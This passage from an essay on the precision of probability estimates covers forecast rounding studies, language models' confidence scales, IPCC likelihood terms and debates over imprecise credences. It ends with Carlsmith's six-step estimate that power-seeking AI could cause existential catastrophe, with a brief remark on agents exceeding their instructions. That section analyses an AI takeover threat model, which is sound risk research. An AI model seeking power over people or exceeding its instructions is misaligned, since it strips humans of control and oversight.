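| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

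Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. They lost more accuracy than other forecasters when their estimates were rounded, which suggests that their finer distinctions carried the most information.

However, their percentages make the loss of accuracy from rounding look larger than it is. With two bins, no forecast can score worse than 0.5625, so an average of 0.093 could not rise by 562 percent. The 562 percent figure is an average of the percentage changes for each question, and it gives great weight to questions on which superforecasters were nearly certain and right. A forecast of 2 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 7.1 percent makes the score almost 13 times higher, but still only 0.0051.

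Averaging percentage changes in Brier scores can make overconfidence look like useful precision. Suppose that events forecast at 2 percent happen 7 percent of the time. Rounding the forecasts to 7.1 percent would improve the expected Brier score from 0.068 to 0.065, but the average percentage change would show a large loss, because scores on 93 percent of the questions would get much worse in proportion. The median has the same bias. The distortion is much smaller in the middle of the scale, where rounding still caused small but statistically significant losses. For forecasts between 43 and 56 percent, rounding to seven bins worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 1.8 percent, and those of forecasters as a whole by 1.3 percent.

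Friedman and colleagues also estimated the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer clearly harmed each person's forecasts. For superforecasters the average was 11.3 bins, which makes each bin about 9 percentage points wide, nearly as wide as the band from 15 to 25 percent. This width is not a margin for error, because the estimate depends partly on how many questions a person answered, as the researchers acknowledged. A longer record can reveal a smaller loss from rounding.

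The forecasts were also short-term. People made them an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study does not measure how finely anyone can judge the probability of an event decades away.

### Round numbers

Someone who says "21 percent" has not necessarily made a finer judgment than someone who says "20 percent". In the Good Judgment data, 49 percent of forecasts were multiples of ten and 25 percent were other multiples of five. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports an earlier finding that superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points, but adds that finer numbers do not automatically improve scores. Similarly, Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters who avoided multiples of ten could not reliably make meaningfully finer distinctions between probabilities than others could. Forecasters with better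 Brier scores could, as could those who had an hour's training in probability or worked in teams. Education and numeracy made no clear difference.

Language models use round numbers even more than people do. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most frequent numbers accounted for at least 78 percent of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, but only 79 percent of those answers were correct.

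When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 20, in effect steps of 5 percentage points, every model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and made the separation worse. The best model, GPT-5.2, improved modestly on the 0-to-20 scale, with its efficiency rising from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is ideal.

Telling a model to avoid round numbers doesn't seem to improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this instruction as one of 37 changes to the wording of a forecasting prompt, using four models that newer ones have since overtaken. On 100 questions, the instruction made the average Brier score 0.011 worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither study measured how much accuracy a model's forecasts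 lose when rounded, since Dai and Wang asked questions with known answers, and Schoenegger and colleagues varied the instructions but not the scale.

### Useful precision without exact knowledge

If rounding makes forecasts less accurate, the finer figures carry information on average, but it does not follow that anybody knew an exact probability. If a forecaster's figures are always 3 percentage points too high or too low, at random, none of them is correct, so none is knowledge of an exact probability. If the true probabilities are spread evenly across the scale, these errors add 0.03² = 0.0009 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. Rounding these incorrect figures to seven bins would still make them less accurate, adding about another 0.0017, because the midpoint of a bin is on average further from the true probability than the forecaster's figure was.

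This forecaster might still know rough claims, such as that a probability is between 15 and 25 percent. But a Brier score doesn't show a forecaster's margin for error. Someone who gives exactly the right probability for 91 events in every hundred, and is 10 percentage points off on the other nine, also adds 0.0009 to their expected score. If they can't tell which nine they misjudged, they could easily have been 10 points off on any of the hundred, and may not know even the rough claim.

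Good calibration doesn't show that each estimate matches the event's actual chance. Suppose that half the events a forecaster calls 20 percent likely have a 5 percent chance of happening and half have a 35 percent chance. About 20 percent of them will happen, so the forecaster is well calibrated even though none of the events had a 20 percent chance. If nothing in the forecaster's evidence distinguishes the two kinds of event, 20 percent may be the right evidential probability for each. The forecaster's record can't confirm this, because it would look the same if the forecaster had overlooked evidence that did distinguish them.

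### How many forecasts it takes

Even groups of events are hard to tell apart if their rates are close. Suppose that a forecaster uses 20 percent and 25 percent as separate categories, and we want to check whether events in the two categories really happen at different rates. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent events needed in each category is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

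The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent probability of detecting the difference. For rates of 20 and 25 percent, n is about 1,090 events in each category, so a forecaster who put ten events a year into each would need 109 years. Separating 20 percent from 21 percent would take about 25,600 events in each category.

The Good Judgment Project collected 888,328 forecasts, but they don't solve this problem because they concerned only 380 questions. If a thousand people forecast the same election, there is still only one outcome. Friedman and colleagues therefore treated each question, rather than each forecast, as one observation. By pooling forecasts from across the scale, they could test whether finer figures helped in general, but not whether events forecast at 20 percent were less likely than events forecast at 25 percent.

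Ranking forecasters can also take hundreds of questions. In MacKay's example, every event has a true probability of 50 percent. One forecaster always says 50 percent, and another is always off by 10 percentage points. The worse forecaster still has a 16 percent chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2 percent chance after 400. MacKay won his department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches, by 0.002 on the Brier score. He estimated that a winner would need a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast football matches, and none of the 21 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

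### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Extinction forecasts often involve much smaller probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such forecasts. They devised a thought experiment about how hard these forecasts are to test. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1 percent for anything below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before there was a 95 percent chance that F had the better average score.

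Narayanan and Kapoor put the number of forecasts needed at about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there G loses very little on average. If the floor is ε, F's average advantage is on the order of ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so it is on the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which is 10⁸ or 10¹² when ε = 0.01.

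These figures are orders of magnitude and leave out constants. A fuller calculation gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score, so the thought experiment understates the difficulty under its own assumptions.

But the task is far easier if F and G forecast the same events. When they forecast different events, as assumed above, most of the variation in their scores comes from luck in which events happen. Forecasters in a tournament can answer the same questions, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models in this way. F and G would then get identical scores on every event with a probability of 1 percent or more, so the luck on those events would cancel out. The number of forecasts needed would fall to roughly 100,000 under either scoring rule.

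Spreading the true probabilities evenly also makes the test inefficient, because F and G agree on 99 percent of the questions. If the tournament asked only about events with probabilities below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament could detect one for frequent events such as equipment failures, but not for human extinction, because there aren't a thousand comparable cases to score.

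They also assume that the organisers always record outcomes correctly, which makes the test too easy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an automated search system resolved forecasting questions. If organisers wrongly record 1 percent of outcomes, even an impossible event will appear to have happened about once in a hundred questions. G's floor then fits the record better than F's true probabilities do. G would get the better score although F is the better forecaster, and more forecasts would only make G's lead clearer.

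### Why the ends of the scale are different

An error of 1 percentage point rarely matters in the middle of the probability scale, but near zero it can be very large in proportion to the true value. Someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million has overestimated it by a factor of ten thousand. Yet the error adds only about 0.0001 to their expected Brier score, the same as saying 21 percent when the true probability is 20 percent.

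The logarithmic score is more sensitive here, but it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The expected penalty is about 0.01 for saying 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million, and about 0.08 for saying one in a million when the true probability is 1 percent. A forecaster who is unsure which figure is right therefore has a reason to choose the higher one.

Average scores also hide skill at judging rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test in which half the questions have a base rate of 50 percent and half a base rate of 5 percent. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50 percent questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Someone with no insight into the rare events gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1 by improving their average on the 50 percent questions from 0.25 to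 0.15.

The rounding study could not examine very small probabilities closely. The lowest of its seven bins ran from 0 to 14 percent, so forecasts of 1 percent and 10 percent both became 7.1 percent. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent made up 19 percent of the data. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1 and 99 percent to avoid infinite penalties, which gave the most confident forecasters the same floor as G.

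Near the ends of the probability scale, however, rounding forecasts towards the middle improved the median scores of forecasters as a whole, the Brier score by 0.5 percent and the logarithmic score by 7.5 percent. Rounding still made superforecasters less accurate there, but their success in telling 2 percent from 7 percent is not evidence that they could tell one in a thousand from one in a million. If the true rate of some kind of event is one in a million, ruling out a rate of 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes about 300 cases in which nothing happens. Ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases, and one in 100,000 about 300,000.

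## The climate panel's likelihood scale: ranges instead of single numbers

Governments want probabilities for climate outcomes that are decades away and will happen at most once, so nobody can build a record of scored forecasts about them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore usually reports a range of probabilities under a name such as "likely".

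### Likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined the names as follows, and the panel was still using the same definitions in 2021:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
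| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Except for "about as likely as not", each of these terms rules out values on only one side, so an outcome with a probability of 96 percent is likely, very likely and extremely likely at once. Mastrandrea and colleagues described the boundaries as "fuzzy", and they need to be, because the guidance implies that if an outcome is likely, every alternative is unlikely. A probability of 66 percent counts as likely but leaves 34 percent for the alternatives, and "unlikely" stops at 33 percent.

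The panel rates confidence separately, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". The rating depends on the quality and amount of the evidence and on the degree of agreement. It is not a probability, so a reader cannot multiply a likelihood of 90 percent by "medium confidence". If a likelihood is given without a confidence level, confidence is high or very high.

Authors should also be only as precise as their evidence allows. For a poorly understood quantity, they should describe only the evidence and how far it agrees. As the evidence improves, they may say whether the quantity is positive or negative, then give its order of magnitude, a range, a probability for that range, and at best a full probability distribution. Mastrandrea and colleagues preferred that authors with enough information give a numerical range, such as 90 to 95 percent, rather than any of the scale's verbal terms.

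### How sensitive the climate is

One of the panel's best-known findings is its estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In the panel's 2021 assessment of the physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues' *Summary for Policymakers* gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range was 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower edge but only medium confidence in the upper one. The IPCC issued a correction to add these two ratings to a figure in the full report that had omitted them. The previous assessment had given no best estimate and a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, twice as wide as the 2021 range.

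The sensitivity is a feature of the Earth, like the path of an asteroid, so the chance that it lies between 2.5 and 4°C is presumably either 0 or 1. "Likely" must therefore express an evidential probability. If S is the sensitivity in degrees, the authors are claiming to know that

Prob(2.5 ≤ S ≤ 4) ≥ 0.66.

This combines a rough claim about a temperature with a one-sided claim about a probability. The very likely range means that there is at most a 10 percent probability that S is below 2 or above 5°C. Even with both ranges, the probability that S is inside the very likely range but outside the likely one could be anything from 0 to 34 percent.

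### Are the edges safe?

Williamson's margin for error principle applies to the panel's scale, although Mastrandrea and colleagues did not discuss it. Suppose the panel can judge the probability of a temperature range to within 5 percentage points. It can then know that the range is likely only if the probability is at least 71 percent, 5 points above the scale's threshold of 66 percent. If the probability is 68 percent, the panel's finding is true but the panel does not know it. It is easier to know that a probability lies within a range than to know its exact value, but the range still has an exact boundary, and the true probability has to be far enough from it.

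A narrow range of temperatures is more useful than a wide one, so authors have a reason to report the narrowest range that still counts as very likely, which is one whose probability is only just 90 percent. Allan and colleagues treat "very likely range" and "90% interval" as equivalent. If the evidential probability of such an interval is exactly 90 percent, then with a margin of 5 points the authors can know that the probability is at least 85 percent, but not that it is at least 90. The fuzzy boundary makes this less serious, since few people would call the finding false if the figure turned out to be 89.

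Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are, citing papers by Patt and Schrag and by Patt and Dessai. They did not quantify this effect. They also noted that people react worse to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving, and suggested that authors report both. If perceived seriousness has a large effect, a reader may believe that a disaster has a 20 percent probability when the author put it below 10 percent. The panel's readers can at least look up the range, which is impossible when an AI developer rates a risk as "low" without giving one.

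### "Roughly" and round numbers

An error of three may embarrass someone who said that 203 people came to a march, but not someone who said 200. Listeners assume that a speaker who gives a round number has chosen the nearest mark on a coarse scale. On a scale of tens, "20 percent" covers 15 to 25 percent, and on a scale of fives it covers 17.5 to 22.5 percent. "21 percent" suggests a scale of single points, whether or not the speaker can judge so finely.

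Adding "roughly" to an estimate changes what would make it wrong. If the true figure is 19 percent, "It isn't 20 percent, it's 19" is pedantic but correct, whereas "It isn't roughly 20 percent, it's 19" is a mistake. This fits Moss's view that "approximately" changes a claim's content. How much "roughly" allows also depends on the number. Someone might call 25 percent roughly 20 percent, but nobody would call 6 percent roughly 1 percent, although both gaps are five percentage points. With small probabilities people seem to care more about ratios, so a risk of one in 10,000 is not roughly 1 percent either.

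In everyday speech, "roughly 20 percent" has no fixed limits such as 15 and 25. A probability of 20 percent clearly counts, 40 clearly doesn't, and 26 is hard to classify. With vague limits, a tenth of a percentage point no longer seems to decide whether a claim is true. But a person can know the exact probability and still be unable to tell whether the rough claim holds. Someone who has counted 26 red balls in an urn of 100 knows the chance of drawing red, but may not know whether it is roughly 20 percent.

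The vagueness of "roughly 20 percent" adds to the uncertainty about the number itself. Suppose everyone accepts 17 to 23 percent as roughly 20, but people disagree about the next 4 points on either side. A forecaster with a margin of 3 points could know that the probability is between 15 and 25 percent if it was anywhere from 18 to 22. But the forecaster could be sure that it was clearly "roughly 20 percent" only if it was exactly 20. At 21, the margin already reaches 24, where people disagree about whether the phrase applies.

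Williamson would say that the vague band has a sharp edge. He argued in his 1994 book *Vagueness* that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can locate, and he explained this ignorance, too, by a margin for error.

### Evidence that supports no single number

Williamson's definition of evidential probability always yields an exact figure, because it starts from one prior. Defenders of imprecise credences, such as the philosopher James Joyce, think evidence often supports no exact figure.

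Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejected the use of ranges for probabilities but gave an example of their appeal. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Any particular answer, such as 54 percent, seems arbitrary, and it is tempting to say only that the probability is somewhere between 10 and 80 percent. A lack of evidence doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because people have almost no evidence about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet 50 percent is clearly about right. A far more intelligent person with the same evidence would seem to have the same difficulty.

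Joyce, in a passage that Elga quotes, called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On his account, a person's state of confidence should consist of every probability function that the evidence does not exclude, and the spread of these functions reflects how indefinite the evidence is. A single number can't show this, because someone might give heads a credence of 0.5 either because a coin has landed heads in half of several thousand tosses or because they know nothing about the coin. Mastrandrea and colleagues had a similar concern when they told climate authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

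If the evidence supports every value from 15 to 25 percent equally, there is no single right figure, so an analyst who says "exactly 20 percent" has neither narrowly missed it nor hit it by luck. The analyst could still be wrong about the range. An analyst who could as easily have judged that the evidence supported 14 to 26 percent does not know that the range is 15 to 25.

Carr (2019) pointed out that precise credences have well-understood rules for how they should fit together, change with new evidence and influence preferences. Much of the case against imprecise credences is that nobody has found equally good rules for them.

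### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Someone who cares only about money hears that they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

For a person with a precise credence p in H, the expected values in dollars are

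Bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p
Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and Bet B if p is above 0.4, so this person always has reason to take at least one. Now consider someone whose credence spans 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of Bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Neither bet is clearly good or bad, so it seems this person may refuse A and then B, and give up a certain $5. Elga thought that no perfectly rational person would do this.

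Elga considered several responses to this problem. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45, and accept both bets. But then they would have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and it is odd to demand a precise price from someone whose evidence does not support a precise probability. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the person's credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make Bet B attractive. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat could make someone more confident that it will rain. Or the person could refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga replied that when Bet B comes, its consequences are the same whether or not the person refused Bet A, so someone who cares only about the money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

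Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thought Elga had not made his case. Elga's reply about plans looks open to doubt. A person who knows both bets are coming can treat them as one decision worth $5, and Elga acknowledged that some theorists think rationality can require people to stick to a plan.

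Even if Elga is right about betting, the evidence may not support one exact number. He allowed that the same evidence might permit several precise credences, so one person could rationally have a credence of 0.18 and another 0.22. Each would need an exact number to bet with, but neither could know that theirs was the number the evidence supported, because the evidence would not favour one over the other.

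Ranges also raise a difficulty about scoring. Joyce holds that credences should be imprecise and, separately, that closeness to the truth makes credences rational. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argued that he cannot hold both views, because imprecise credences have no strictly proper scoring rule, i.e., no rule that rewards honest reporting as the Brier score does. If they are right, a forecasting tournament cannot reward honest ranges in the way it rewards honest numbers.

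### White's painted coin

Roger White's objection uses a game in which the player has no idea whether some claim q is true, but White knows. He writes q on one side of a fair coin and not-q on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints the coin so that the player can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with q showing.

The player now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if q is true. Take one probability function from the player's set, and let x be the probability that it gives to q. The coin shows q either because q is true and it landed heads, which has a probability of x/2, or because q is false and it landed tails, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2. So once q is showing,

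Prob(heads) = (x/2) / [x/2 + (1 − x)/2] = x.

If the player's credence in q covered every value from 0 to 1, their credence in heads, which had been exactly 0.5, now covers the same range. If the coin had shown not-q, their credence in heads would have been 1 − x, which spreads just as widely. The player can therefore tell in advance that looking at the coin will make their precise credence in heads imprecise, whichever side comes up. Philosophers call this dilation, and White thought it made no sense for a coin the player knows to be fair.

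Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum replied in a 2015 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) that the game was bound to give strange results because the player learns an "if and only if" statement. The formula supports them, because a player with a precise credence of 0.2 in q who saw the coin land on q would become only 20 percent confident that a fair coin had landed heads. Most people would also find that surprising.

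In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argued that Joyce's account can still lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under this principle, roughly, people's present credences should match the credences they expect to have later. Topey concluded that defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that credences in White's game should be precise. Williamson's clock model, in which reflection fails, does not provide such a reason, because the viewer of the clock cannot tell exactly what their evidence is, while White's player can see which side of the coin is up. A more promising reply is that each function in the player's set obeys the principle on its own. It gives heads a probability of x after one result and 1 − x after the other, and since the two results are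 equally likely, the average is 0.5. The range of probabilities widens only for the set as a whole, and a defender of Joyce could deny that a rule for single functions must also govern sets.

### Ranges that never narrow

Rinard argued in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a person who starts with the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, could in some cases never learn from experience. That range might seem necessary for someone who knows nothing relevant to the question.

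The problem arises even with a simple urn, whose balls are either all red or half red and half black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and repeats this n times, getting red every time. A probability function that began by giving "all red" a probability of x now gives it

x / [x + (1 − x)/2ⁿ].

After 20 red draws, a function that started at 1 percent has reached 99.99 percent, but one that started at one in a billion has reached only about 0.1 percent. The set also contains functions that started even lower, so some remain close to 0 however many red balls the person draws, and the range never narrows.

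Starting with a slightly smaller range avoids this. If the initial range is 1 to 99 percent, ten red draws raise its lower edge to 91 percent. If the lower edge starts at 0.1 percent, the same draws raise it only to 51 percent. The person needs a reason to prefer one starting point to the other, but people adopt imprecise credences largely to avoid such arbitrary choices.

### Do imprecise credences have sharp edges?

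Rinard (2017) argued in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* that sharp edges are a problem for imprecise credences in general. An exact credence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow would be arbitrary, but so would an exact upper edge for a range of credences. It is hard to see why that edge should be 0.0001 and not 0.00009 or 0.000121.

Adding a category of borderline values around the edge creates a new sharp line between the borderline values and the clear ones. Adding borderline cases of borderline cases, and so on without end, still leaves a line around the values that are clear at every level. Degrees of truth do not help either, since they leave a line between statements that are completely true and statements that fall just short. Rinard concluded that no way of sorting all the numbers into such categories is correct. She meant this as a claim about belief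 itself, not about people's ability to describe it. She acknowledged that her conclusion requires a non-classical logic that gives up the law that every statement is either true or not true, and she did not try to supply one.

Rinard also proposed a more modest way to use ranges. If someone's attitude to a claim is somewhere from 0.15 to 0.25, they are more confident of it than of anything they give a credence below 0.15, and less confident of it than of anything they give a credence above 0.25. The range doesn't imply anything about how their confidence compares with the credences in between. A wider range, such as 0.1 to 0.3, is then also accurate, and there may be no narrowest accurate range. A person asked about narrower and narrower ranges could say yes to the first few and later decline to answer, without committing to an exact point at which the ranges stopped being accurate.

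The climate panel's one-sided terms already work similarly, since an author who calls an outcome "likely" has not denied that it is very likely. Rinard's proposal also fits well with margins for error. She and Williamson disagree about whether vague words have sharp boundaries, but both give people a reason to state a comfortably wide range instead of looking for the narrowest correct one.

### An unknown number or no number

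An analyst who says "between 15 and 25 percent" may think that the evidence supports one exact figure in that range but that nobody can tell which, or may agree with Joyce that it supports no exact figure. The two views differ about what analysts could learn from more inquiry.

When an onlooker with a fixed margin for error glimpsed an urn with 20 red balls, the evidential probability of drawing red was exactly 20 percent, but the onlooker could not know this. If they later count the balls and have their eyesight tested, they can work out what probability the glimpse had supported. The stranger's bag is different, if Joyce is right. Suppose someone looks inside and finds that six of the ten remaining objects are tubes of toothpaste. The probability that the next object will be toothpaste is now 60 percent, if the stranger picks at random. But this does not show that the first three objects,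 two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish, had supported a probability of 60 percent, and no further discovery could show which single number they had supported.

Climate sensitivity is an unknown quantity that scientists can measure better over time. It is less clear whether the evidence in 2021 supported an exact probability that it lay between 2.5 and 4°C. If scientists found out that the sensitivity was 3.2°C, they would still not know whether that probability had been 70 or 80 percent. To investigate, separate teams would have to reassess the 2021 evidence. If their figures converged as they corrected one another's mistakes, this would suggest that there was one right answer. If the figures stayed apart because the teams had started from different but equally reasonable priors, Joyce's account would look more plausible, although a follower of Williamson could still insist that one of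 the priors was correct and that nobody knew which.

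## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that divides one route to AI catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to review the report and supply their own figures. Because Carlsmith set out every step, we can work out how much an error in each would change his overall estimate.

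### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By "existential catastrophe" he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. People could survive such an event, for example if they permanently lost control of the world to AI systems. AI systems are "misaligned" if their objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

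The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some kind of work that brings power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and their plans take account of what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
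| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

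The total is the product of the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051.

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, but he thought differences of that size were "in the noise anyway".

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10 percent. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports that a search for new figures for the separate premises found none. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the product of all six would have risen only to 9.9 percent, so he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four, or about scenarios outside the argument. Like NASA's revision in the case of the asteroid, this one does not by itself show that the earlier figure was imprecise, because Carlsmith may have had new evidence.

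AI companies' progress with agents in 2025 and 2026 is evidence mainly about premises 1 and 2, whether developers can build such systems and have strong reasons to. Cases in which agents exceed their instructions can raise or lower the estimates for premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith gave a 35 percent probability that power-seeking would not cause $1 trillion of damage, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. No failure so far has caused close to that much damage. Recent events provide much less evidence about whether such a failure would grow until humanity lost power, or how bad that would be.

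The reviewers disagreed widely. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* found ten reviews that gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. After adjusting all the figures to fit a slightly different question, it repeatedly picked one person's answer to each premise at random and combined them. Between 35 and 40 percent of the combinations gave a risk below 3 percent, although the average was around 15 percent. Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that another 21 people, all superforecasters, assessed the argument in 2023.

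### How margins multiply

Carlsmith called his figures subjective credences. To apply a margin for error to them, we have to treat them as estimates of something, and the natural candidate is how probable each premise was on the evidence he had in 2021. He did not give a margin for each premise, so the following calculation is an illustration and not his own. Suppose that all six figures are correct, but that he can judge each one only to within 10 percentage points. He can then know at most that the probability of the first premise is between 55 and 75 percent, that the probability of the second is between 70 and 90 percent, and so on, with the last range stopping at 100 percent. The lowest and highest possible products are

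"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Its estimates of 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95 give a total of about 5%. Lowering each estimate by 0.10 gives 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.016, or 1.6%. Raising each by 0.10, with the last capped at 1.00, gives 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.127, or 12.7%, which is about eight times the lower result.

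So from these six ranges he could work out only that the total is between 1.6 and 12.7 percent. The top of this range is about 8 times the bottom. Other margins give these results:

| Margin on each premise | Lowest product | Highest product | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.2% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 5 points | 3.0% | 8.4% | 2.8 |
| 10 points | 1.6% | 12.7% | 7.8 |
| 20 points | 0.4% | 26.0% | 71 |

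The premises at 40 percent contribute most of the uncertainty in the total. Raising one of them from 30 to 50 percent increases the product by two-thirds, whereas raising a premise from 85 to 100 percent increases it by less than a fifth. An analyst could therefore narrow the total range more by studying how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, or how far a large failure would spread, than by studying whether a permanent loss of human power would be catastrophic.

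The margin on the total is clearer as a factor than in percentage points. The total could be as low as about a third of Carlsmith's 5.1 percent or as high as about 2.5 times it. "5.1 percent, plus or minus 7.5 points" would include negative probabilities, and "plus or minus 3.5 points" would leave out everything between 8.6 and 12.7 percent. Factors also make it easier to calculate how errors in the premises affect their product. If someone can judge each of six premises to within a factor of 1.1, they can judge the product to within a factor of 1.1⁶, or about 1.8. To judge the product to within a factor of 2, they would need to judge each premise to within a factor of about 1.12, which for a premise at 40 percent means between about 36 and 45 percent.

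Factors can also mislead if they are applied to the probability of safety instead of the risk of catastrophe. A risk between 1.6 and 12.7 percent means a probability of safety between 87.3 and 98.4 percent, and the higher of those two figures is only 1.13 times the lower. Converting the probabilities to odds avoids this problem. The odds of catastrophe range from about 1:61 to about 1:7, and their ratio is 8.8 whether one gives the odds for catastrophe or against it. For probabilities this small, though, a factor on the risk itself is close enough and easier to understand.

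### From six ranges to one

We deduce the range of the product from six claims, each of which gives a lower and upper bound for one probability. Someone might know all six and still wonder whether they know the conclusion. This is a smaller version of the difficulty with the checked list of 500 historical claims. If each of the six claims is 95 percent likely to be right and the errors are independent, the probability that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent.

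In "Probability and Danger", Williamson defended multi-premise closure, the principle that people who competently deduce a conclusion from several things they know come to know the conclusion. His later treatment of that list relies on this principle. Science depends on mathematics, and Williamson pointed out that the main role of mathematics in science is to extend knowledge by deduction.

Closure fits Williamson's view of safety. If the probability of each premise lies within its range in every close possibility, then in every close possibility all six lie within their ranges, and so does their product, so combining the premises doesn't make the conclusion less safe. Williamson accepted that, in extreme cases, people can know things that were objectively improbable.

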